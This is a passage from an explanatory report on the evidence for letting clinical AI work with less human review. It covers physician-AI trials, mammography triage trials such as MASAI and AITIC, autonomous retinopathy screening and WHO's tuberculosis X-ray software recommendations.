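| Goh, 2024 | 50 physicians, six diagnostic cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
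| Goh, 2025 | 92 physicians, five management cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | 20 physicians, 302 published diagnostic puzzles | PaLM 2, adapted | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | 46 physicians, 320 dermatology questions | Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 | 97 physicians, ten kidney cases | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

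The studies measured different things, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In every row, the doctor with AI scored between the doctor alone and the AI alone, but the gap from the AI alone ranges from less than one percentage point to almost 20. The second-newest kind of model in the table is already well behind. In tests of CORA by Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 correctly answered 62.2% of open-ended questions from recent case reports, and GPT-5 correctly answered 80.5%.

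In the kidney trial, doctors using GPT-5 lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 178 responses, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Only one of the 69 responses that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion, so automation bias was a small problem in this trial.

A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reluctance with a newer model. In a randomised study from April 2026, 101 US generalists wrote management plans for cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Each physician had two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Physicians who used the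 AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and left out many of its appropriate recommendations.

The second step of the argument describes well what usually happens in experiments, but it is weaker as a general rule. Everett and colleagues had a clinician and an AI assess each case separately before the AI combined their views. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. Neither of the scores with AI differed significantly from the 90% that the AI scored alone. The essay also extends its conclusion to humans *on* the loop, but none of these studies tested that position, because the physicians decided every final answer.

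### When the pair can beat both members

A clinician and a model working together can outperform the better of the two only if they make different mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals measure this before adopting a model, by having clinicians and the model answer the same cases independently. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The model alone makes 75 errors, and a pair that always trusted whichever member was right on each case would make 15.

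But the doctor has to decide whether to use their own answer or the model's in the 140 cases where only one of the two is wrong. Always using the model's answer would be right in 80 of these (57%), so the doctor has to choose correctly more often than that to improve on the model. Choosing correctly 80% of the time would bring the total down to 43 errors, while choosing correctly half the time would bring it up to 85.

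The counts from the CORA study allow the same calculation with real physicians. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%), while the physicians' final answer was right in only 141 (64%), which is the main reason their review of CORA added errors. The physicians knew some things that CORA got wrong, but they could not reliably tell when to rely on that knowledge. If they had always chosen the right answer of the two, their overall accuracy would have risen to 94%, well above CORA's 87.5%.

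This calculation partly supports Emanuel and colleagues. As with the review formula, the standard the doctor has to meet rises as the model improves, because a better model is right in a larger share of their disagreements.

How much the mistakes of doctors and AI differ depends partly on the cases. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other, so a doctor may add something that a second model cannot. But a second model is much cheaper, and Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work.

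It also matters whether the doctor or the AI answers first. In an analysis of 58 cases from Everett's trial, the AI listed every one of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Because an AI that copies the doctor can't catch the doctor's mistakes, Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the model's, and hospitals to send disagreements to a second clinician. This preserves two independent opinions, but the doctor must still do the whole task every time, which gives up much of the time AI might have saved.

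Dividing the work may be more practical. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. In a clinic, a doctor might examine the patient and find out what they want from treatment while the AI works through the possible diagnoses. The doctor would then contribute information that a model reading only the notes lacks, such as that the patient is confused or in pain, instead of a second opinion on the same text. A human has no such extra information in chess, where both partners see the whole board and where, as Medical Economics points out, programs had surpassed even the best teams of humans and programs by 2017.

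### From test scores to patients

In most of the studies, the doctor and the AI work from a finished account of the case. Somebody has already asked the right questions and left out most of what is irrelevant. Real patients may forget a symptom or describe it badly. When Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases that should not have affected the advice, every model they tested did worse. Even a real improvement in a doctor's work may not help patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, Ranji points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. That trial tested doctors with AI, so it does not show how AI would have done alone.

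Diagnosis is also only part of the job. Brodeur and colleagues note that decisions in an emergency department are often about how urgently patients need care, where they should go and what to do immediately. Ferber and colleagues, in a simulated emergency department built from 574 past cases, found that AI diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly but requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures. Physicians did worse on both counts, at 78.1% and 38.3%, so the study is not evidence that doctors manage patients better than AI. It does show that accuracy in diagnosis is a poor guide to how well either will manage the patient.

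Average scores can also hide rare errors that cause severe harm. Wu and colleagues asked specialists to rate how harmful it would be to take or omit each of 4,249 possible actions. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test, which a reviewer may find harder to notice than a wrong drug. The scoring was strict and often counted a step as missing if the model had only implied it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

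The Science paper is less reassuring about such errors than its averages suggest. In 18 teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The paper's 76 emergency patients are also too few to reveal rare failures, since an error that occurs once in 500 cases has only about a 14% chance of appearing among them. Doctors make rare and grave errors too, and Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often they misdiagnose patients.

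For these reasons the essay's conclusion goes further than its evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol commented that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Science paper, told Narang (2026) that the model's diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but that deploying it would not by itself improve patient care. Emanuel and colleagues concede that few of the studies involved live patients, which they blame partly on liability and payment rules that make it hard to test AI without a doctor.

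### What doctors say they are for

Some defences of doctors accept the experimental results. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary published in BMJ Digital Health & AI three months before the JAMA essay, acknowledges that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform humans who have access to the same AI. This contradicts what the commentary calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. But the commentary compares the studies to licensing examinations, which isolate one part of a doctor's work, and notes that many participants had never used advanced generative AI. Better training might therefore narrow the gap. It calls for studies in live clinics and for researchers to reconsider which qualities only human professionals can provide.

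The American Medical Association (AMA) is firmer. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society on the physician's role in the age of AI. As Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* describes it, individual tasks will change but the physician's lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology, will not. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine.

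The AMA has a stake in this question because it represents doctors, who could lose work, income and authority if insurers paid for care without them. It also maintains the billing codes for such services. Its members have a stake too, so their views are not independent support for its position. In a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, 99% of respondents said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

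The framework's case is strongest for work the experiments did not measure. It makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "circumstances, preferences, and goals", and a score for diagnostic accuracy does not capture whether a frail patient would rather avoid an operation. The case is weaker for integrating evidence and balancing risks, which the framework also assigns to physicians, because the studies tested parts of that work and AI often did it better. Price argues that explaining a result and checking it are different jobs, so the need for human connection does not by itself justify reviewing every output.

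## Sorting cases so that clinicians see only some of them

A hospital can also divide the work by case. In *selective automation*, the software settles the cases it scores as clear-cut, and a clinician decides the rest. A clinician who checks an accurate system's easiest outputs spends many hours to catch very few errors, and could spend those hours on harder cases instead.

Sorting keeps a human in the loop only for patients whose cases go to a clinician. The software settles the other cases with the human out of the loop, or near it if somebody can still call a duty doctor.

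### Thresholds and coverage

The software gives each case a score that rises with the estimated chance of disease, and the hospital chooses a threshold. The software reports cases below the threshold as normal and adds those above it to a clinician's list.

*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the software handles without a clinician. The error rate within that share also matters. For this kind of sorting, it is the proportion of cleared patients who have the disease. If coverage is 60% and two in every 1,000 cleared patients are ill, 12 ill people in every 10,000 patients get an all-clear that no clinician has checked (10,000 × 0.6 × 0.002).

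Raising the threshold lets the software clear more cases, but the added cases look more suspicious than those already cleared, so the error rate normally rises too. With a given piece of software, a hospital can lower the error rate only by sending more cases back to clinicians. There is no accepted way to choose the threshold. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about mammography and proposes a framework for finding the best threshold, developed on 114,229 mammograms from a single site.

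### Ten thousand mammograms

In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI system called Vara on Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had already read each image, and the researchers knew which women later turned out to have breast cancer, so they could count the cancers that would have gone unread at different thresholds.

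The radiologists had found some of these cancers at screening. The others were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening examination has missed them or before the next one is due. In this study, that mostly meant within two years of a normal result. The table gives rounded results per 10,000 examinations.

| Images left unread | Cancers among them | Found by the radiologists | Missed by the radiologists | Cancers per 1,000 unread images |
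|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 7,000 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 8,000 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| 9,000 | 15.1 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| All 10,000 | 76.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |

At 70% coverage, 7,000 images go unread, and about seven of them are from women with cancer. The radiologists had missed six of those seven too, so the programme would have missed only about one more cancer by leaving these images unread. Sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%.

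To find that one cancer, two radiologists must each read 7,000 images, for a total of 14,000 readings. Extending coverage from 80% to 90% saves another 2,000 readings but misses about two more cancers that radiologists would have found, or one for roughly every 900 readings saved. Very few cancers are missed when radiologists stop reading the first few thousand images, but the rate rises sharply by the last thousand, so a programme that looks only at average accuracy may set its threshold much too high or much too low.

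Radiologists could also use the time saved on clear images to find cancers elsewhere. Vara has a second score, which picks out the most suspicious images as a safety net. The top 1% on this score contained 147 interval cancers, or about 1.4 per 10,000 examinations, slightly more than the one per 10,000 lost at 70% coverage. But the programme would not catch all of these, because in 51 cases at least one radiologist had already been suspicious enough to send the images to a consensus meeting, and 21 of those women had gone on to further tests that found nothing.

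Radiologists had found 107 cancers among the 70% of images with the lowest scores, the group that the software cleared. About 85% of these cancers were invasive, and 12 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. Twelve cases in a million examinations is a very low rate, but each would be hard to explain to the woman, because either radiologist would have spotted a cancer that the software cleared.

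Hovda and colleagues also had an advantage over a working clinic, because they scored all the images before choosing the cutoff that gave exactly 70% coverage. A clinic has to fix the cutoff in advance and accept whatever coverage results.

### Learning when to defer

A simple threshold takes no account of whether the clinician would do any better. Computer scientists have developed methods, called *learning to defer*, that estimate this too. Developers train the software on past cases for which they have the true outcome, the AI's answer and a clinician's independent answer. For each new case, the software then estimates two chances: *a*, that the AI is wrong, and *h*, that the clinician would be wrong. The hospital also sets a cost, *c*, for the clinician's time. The software hands over the case only if:

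h + c < a

Suppose that *c* is 1%, so the hospital considers 100 extra readings worthwhile if they prevent more than one error. The figures in the table are invented.

| Chest X-ray | AI wrong (a) | Radiologist wrong (h) | h + c | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | AI |
| Faint nodule | 20% | 8% | 9% | Radiologist |
| Badly blurred image | 30% | 30% | 31% | AI |

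A rule based only on the AI's confidence would send the blurred image to the radiologist, who can't read it either. Taking another X-ray would be better, so a practical system needs that option too. The formula also treats all errors alike, so a hospital that considers missed cancers worse than false alarms would have to give missed cancers more weight.

Learning to defer automates a choice that the physicians in the CORA study made badly. But the method requires an estimate of how well clinicians perform on every kind of case, including the kinds they will stop seeing. Once the software is in use, clinicians no longer answer the cases it keeps, so the estimate of *h* for those cases gradually goes out of date. The estimate is also an average over many clinicians, while the person on duty may be an expert or a trainee.

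### MASAI removed the second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest randomised trial of sorting in breast screening, was more cautious than the Norwegian calculation because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. In the trial's AI group, software scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software replaced the second reader for most women and also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

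Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading and excluded 19 from the analysis. The table combines percentages from their paper with counts from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

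| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and took 44% less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already suggested that detection was not falling. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the difference in detection at that stage narrowly missed statistical significance, and radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests, compared with 2.0% in the other group.

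The trial mainly tested whether AI would make interval cancers more common. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is just under 20%, so the result narrowly meets the standard, but the reduction could be due to chance. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that had reached the stage at which tumours are usually more than two centimetres across (38 against 48), but the researchers present these differences only as a description.

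The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but interval cancers fell by only 11. If the extra cancers would all have appeared within two years without AI, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Most of them would probably have come to light at the next screening, later still, or never. Finding them early may save some women's lives and lead others to have treatment they did not need, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these outcomes.

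MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it, but much weaker evidence for removing the remaining radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A programme that left every examination with a lower score unread would have missed the other 12.9%, which a radiologist had a chance to find in MASAI.

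Other large trials keep the same safeguard. In one part of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, one radiologist reads examinations that the software rates as low to medium risk, and two read the high-risk ones. A British trial described in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. It will test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. NHS England's national clinical director for cancer has promised that a specialist will still see every scan.

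Which reader the AI replaces can also matter. RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* describes a simulation on more than 249,000 mammograms from southern Denmark. Replacing the first reader with AI kept detection steady, while replacing the second lowered sensitivity by 1.5%. Either change cut the number of readings by almost half. Sensitivity probably fell because the second readers were better. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish population study, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so the researchers expected to miss some cancers by replacing them.

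### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a Spanish trial, AITIC, that went further and tested having no radiologist read low-risk images. Between 2022 and 2024, 31,301 women in Córdoba had a routine screening examination, and the researchers processed each examination in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI strategy, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classed scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

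The software cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6% coverage), and the number of readings fell from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198, with 174 found by both. Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, 11 were in examinations that the software had cleared and 13 were in examinations that radiologists had read with AI support.

Radiologists recalled 5.5% of women under the AI strategy instead of 4.8%, or about 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers detected. The researchers had allowed for a relative increase of no more than 5%, and the actual increase was almost 15%. These figures support OncoDaily, which says that recall did not meet the trial's standard, although Allegretto reports that it met the standard in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

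Two of the 11 cleared cancers were among the 17,333 women who had ordinary digital mammography, a rate of about 1.2 per 10,000. This is close to the Norwegian figure of 1.1 at 70% coverage, although the software was different. The other nine were among the 13,968 women who had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered picture of the breast. Their rate was 6.4 per 10,000, more than five times as high. The numbers are small and most of these cancers were subtle, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis should not assume that a threshold tested on ordinary mammograms is equally safe.

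No woman in AITIC depended on the software's all-clear, because two radiologists also read her images in the usual way. This made the trial safe and allowed the researchers to find the 11 cancers, but it also meant they could not compare interval cancers under the two strategies, as MASAI did. A randomised trial would have to leave some women's images unread by radiologists and follow those women for years. The Spanish researchers call for more work on the legal and safety questions first, according to Allegretto.

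### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and smears

Outside breast screening, some systems already clear patients without a clinician's review. Oxipit's ChestLink reports normal chest X-rays on its own and removes them from the radiologists' list. It has European certification in class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes for medical devices. Hardian Health, a consultancy whose clients include Oxipit, praises this design in *Clinician in the AI Loop* because not every X-ray needs a human reader. It describes the people who regularly audit a sample of the reports as "on the loop", but they are out of the loop if the audit comes too late to help the patient.

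The amount of work such systems save varies widely. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review of the published studies, found that software could clear between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays, with an average of 42.3%. The results varied mainly because the studies chose different patients. In a large study of more than half a million real cases, the software could clear 54.8%, which the review treats as a realistic expectation for a general population.

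On average, the software flagged 97.8% of abnormal X-rays (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%), whereas radiologists' sensitivity in earlier research ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%. This comparison favours the software, which only has to flag an image as needing attention, while a radiologist must then recognise what is wrong. If radiologists detect 90% of abnormalities and their misses are unrelated to the software's, the two stages together would detect about 88% (0.978 × 0.90). If the software cleared only abnormal images that the radiologists would have missed anyway, the total would stay at 90%. The Norwegian mammograms suggest that the actual result can be close to the second case, but a hospital needs its own radiologists' readings to find out.

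Skin Analytics' DERM analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions for signs of cancer. The English health service uses it for patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently with suspected skin cancer. Where a hospital lets DERM work autonomously, patients whose lesions it classes as benign can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review. In 2025 DERM received European certification in class III, the highest-risk class. That year NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, recommended its use while hospitals gather more evidence. Hardian Health cites Skin Analytics as proof that a manufacturer that accepts a higher burden of evidence can claim that clinicians may rely on an output without reviewing it.

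This kind of clearance is older than modern AI. Laboratory staff used to examine every cervical smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, which is tiring work because most smears are normal. In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that scanned and ranked the slides, for use in primary screening. Laboratories could file the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, without anyone looking at them. Staff still had to examine all the others, and the machine selected at least 15% of slides for a second human check. The 25% cap was well below the 63.6% coverage in the Spanish trial, and part of the time saved went to the extra review of riskier slides.

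### Where sorting fails

A threshold that is safe for one group of patients may not be safe for another. Suppose software flags 97.8% of abnormal chest X-rays and clears 60% of normal ones, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients. The first hospital mainly X-rays patients referred by family doctors, and 10% of its X-rays are abnormal. The second treats very ill patients, and 60% of its X-rays are abnormal.

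| | 10% abnormal | 60% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 540 | 240 |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared | 2.2 | 13.2 |
| Coverage | 54% | 25% |
| Abnormal share of cleared X-rays | 0.4% | 5.2% |

The second hospital saves less than half as much work as the first, and its all-clears are wrong about 13 times as often. The real gap could be narrower, because very ill patients may have more obvious abnormalities, or wider, because they may be harder to X-ray well. Only later diagnoses or an audit of cleared cases would reveal the wrong all-clears.

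Equipment also matters. Hovda and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer would score higher than one without. It was 92.7% at breast centres with Siemens machines and 89.5% at the centre with GE machines, although other differences between the centres may explain part of this gap. Kalyan Sivasailam, who founded an Indian company that sells AI for radiology, told the news agency PTI, in remarks published by The Telegraph India, that MASAI's results would be difficult to repeat in India, where equipment is fragmented and image quality varies widely between large cities and rural districts. His commercial interest in the technology makes his caution more persuasive.

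Software updates can change how cases are sorted even if patients and machines stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% when researchers replaced the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of interval cancers with that score barely changed (45.0% and 44.5%). This update was an improvement, but it changed what a given score meant. A hospital therefore has to test its threshold again after every update.

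The software may also clear a patient who has a problem it was not trained to detect. A mammography system has the fairly well-defined task of looking for breast cancer. A normal chest X-ray report covers much more, because a radiologist would be expected to mention a broken rib, a misplaced feeding tube or a mass at the edge of the image. Software that detects 20 lung diseases very well cannot safely issue that report unless it also recognises when an image shows any other problem. Similarly, a skin system assesses only the photographed mole, while a dermatologist examining the patient might also have noticed the one next to it.

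Some cases never get a usable score. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* followed routine screening in Aberdeen in 2023. An old coding error prevented the images of 4,992 women, or 29.1%, from reaching the AI. Of the examinations that did reach it, the system could not read 10.4% because of its exclusion criteria. If a similar system cleared 70% of the examinations it could read, the exclusions would reduce the share of all examinations it cleared to about 63%, and an IT fault of the same size would reduce that share further, to about 44%. Radiologists in Aberdeen were reading the images anyway, so patients did not have to wait. A hospital that had already cut its radiologists' hours to match the expected savings would have had no radiologists available to read them.

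Finally, sorting changes the work that remains. In the Norwegian data, 7.7 of every 1,000 women had cancer. If the software cleared 70% of the images, about 23 of every 1,000 women in the remaining group would have cancer. This may help radiologists, who find it hard to stay alert when almost every image is normal. But each image they read is more likely to be difficult. In AITIC, radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose images they read under the AI strategy, compared with 4.8% under standard reading.

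The saving in time is therefore probably smaller than the saving in readings. If a cleared image would have taken a radiologist half as long to read as one of the others, removing 63.6% of the images would save only about 47% of the reading time. A manager who cut staff by nearly two thirds would then leave the remaining radiologists with about 50% more work than they had time for, all of it on the images most likely to show cancer.

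## Tests reported without a specialist

When breast-screening software clears some images, radiologists still read the rest. For some other tests, no specialist reads any case. The software's result goes straight to the patient or to a family doctor, nurse or health worker who could not have interpreted the test alone. The main examples are eye screening for people with diabetes and chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Hospital laboratories have long released most blood results without a specialist's review, using rules much simpler than AI, although specialists still check about a fifth of samples.

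### An eye test in a family doctor's office

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, costs more than 24,000 people in the United States some of their vision each year, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, moves the test to the office of the doctor they already visit. It has four steps:

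1. A member of the clinic's staff, after four hours of training, takes two photographs of each eye.
2. Within seconds, an algorithm checks that the photographs show the right part of the retina and that the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they are not, the operator tries again, and if that fails the system recommends drops to widen the pupils.
3. A second algorithm looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines its findings into one result, which is that it has or has not detected "more than mild" retinopathy.
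4. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. The others repeat the test after a year.

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Expert photographers also took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them. The table covers the 852 people with a complete grading.

| Software's output | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
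|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Image quality insufficient | 10 | 23 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. These figures leave out the 33 people with poor images, so the system's usefulness also depends on what a clinic does with them. If the clinic refers them all, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) get a referral, compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home.

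The software detected all 16 cases of the most advanced form of the disease. In three earlier studies of different patients, ophthalmologists who examined eyes without photographs had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over. It was the first authorised diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that did not need a clinician to interpret the image as well. Some of the trial's authors had ties to IDx, which made the system, so later results from ordinary clinics are an important check.

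### Retinal screening in ordinary clinics

*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, found that the share of unreadable images ranged from 3% to 24%. But in *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, which tested another system, EyeArt, only four of 1,996 photographs were unusable. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) reports that sensitivity and specificity both fell significantly when the researchers included patients without usable images. Cataracts and small pupils made usable images harder to get.

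A low rate of rejected images can also mean that the software is issuing results for images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different AI system used at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50 and issued a result for the other 46. It also detected only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can threaten sight.

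False referrals are common too. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* covers 1,051 patients who had routine screening in 2025. The software flagged 271 of them, including all 25 who had at least moderate retinopathy, though with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. Referring everyone it flagged would have sent about 11 people to an ophthalmologist for each one who needed to go, but that is still about three quarters fewer people than if every patient had been referred.

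A referral helps only if the patient attends. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Every participant offered autonomous AI at a diabetes appointment completed the eye test, while only 22% of those given an ordinary referral completed an examination. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye-care provider.

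These figures and the sensitivity of IDx-DR give a rough idea of how much attendance matters. Of 100 people with retinopathy that needs a specialist, the software would flag 87, and 64% of those, or 56 people, would see a specialist. With an ordinary referral, 22 of the 100 would. The software would need a sensitivity of only about 34% to match a referral to an ophthalmologist who never missed a case. However, the two trials studied different age groups, and the calculation leaves out the harm to the 13 people with a false all-clear, who may put off a proper examination.

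Faster results can improve attendance at referrals. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial in which 275 people whom the AI had identified for referral received their results either immediately or after a human had graded their images. Of those who got immediate results, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

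Clinics now have more autonomous systems to consider. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020. It also reports that IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract and claims deployment in more than 1,000 clinics. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) present three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in over 1,200 patients. The paper has authors from the company that makes the system. The maker of LumineticsCore has also funded a study of LumineticsGo, which may reach more clinics because it uses a cheaper handheld camera. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, this camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, so the software has less to examine.

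### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

More than ten million people develop tuberculosis each year, and public health authorities never learn of over three million of them, according to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025). A chest X-ray can show who needs further tests, but many places have nobody trained to read it. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended allowing software to replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 or over. The recommendation covers both screening, which looks for disease in people who have not sought care, and triage, which decides what further tests a patient needs. WHO made the recommendation conditional because the evidence was of low certainty.

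The software scores each X-ray, and people whose score is above a threshold have a further test, usually on a sputum sample. The software replaces the person who reads the X-ray, but it does not make the diagnosis.

WHO's expert group compared three commercial products with human readers in three independent evaluations, using a threshold for each product that gave about 90% sensitivity. The group could not pool the results because of methodological problems, so it reported ranges instead of averages.

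| Use and reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening, human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage, software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage, human | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The group concluded that software and human readers differed little. Matching human readers was a modest standard, because in screening neither they nor the software reached WHO's target of 70% specificity. But the group pointed out that general practitioners without training in radiology often read these X-rays, and that these doctors may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations.

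The recommendation covers only frontal images and tuberculosis of the lungs, and it excludes children. Software trained on adults may miss the disease in children because their X-rays often show swollen lymph nodes or faint changes instead of the cavities common in adults (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*).

WHO also calls local calibration essential, because the same product with the same threshold performed very differently from place to place. Each programme therefore has to choose its own threshold. Sung and colleagues screened 52,835 people in Uganda with portable X-ray machines and qXR, software that gives scores from 0 to 1. The table applies their estimates of sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people, of whom 80 have tuberculosis, roughly the rate in the study.

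| Threshold | Ill people found | Ill people missed | Sputum tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (manufacturer's recommendation) | 63 | 17 | 579 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 8 | 1,699 |

The lower threshold finds about nine more people with tuberculosis but requires 1,120 more sputum tests, or about 130 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many tests the local laboratory can do.

Even these estimates rest on an assumption about missed cases, as would those of any programme that never tests people with low scores. The researchers did not ask people with scores below 0.1 for sputum, so they assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true share were 0.3%, sensitivity would fall from 79.1% to 65.6% at the higher threshold and from 89.9% to 74.5% at the lower one.

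WHO (2025) kept the recommendation and the minimum age. WHO also extended the choice of products in June 2025 by approving six, according to an announcement reposted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). People who screen positive must still have a confirmatory test before treatment. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) notes that neither the 2021 guideline nor the 2025 policy statement sets a universal threshold. Nguyen and colleagues want programmes to repeat their local checks after substantial software updates.

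### Blood results that pass the rules

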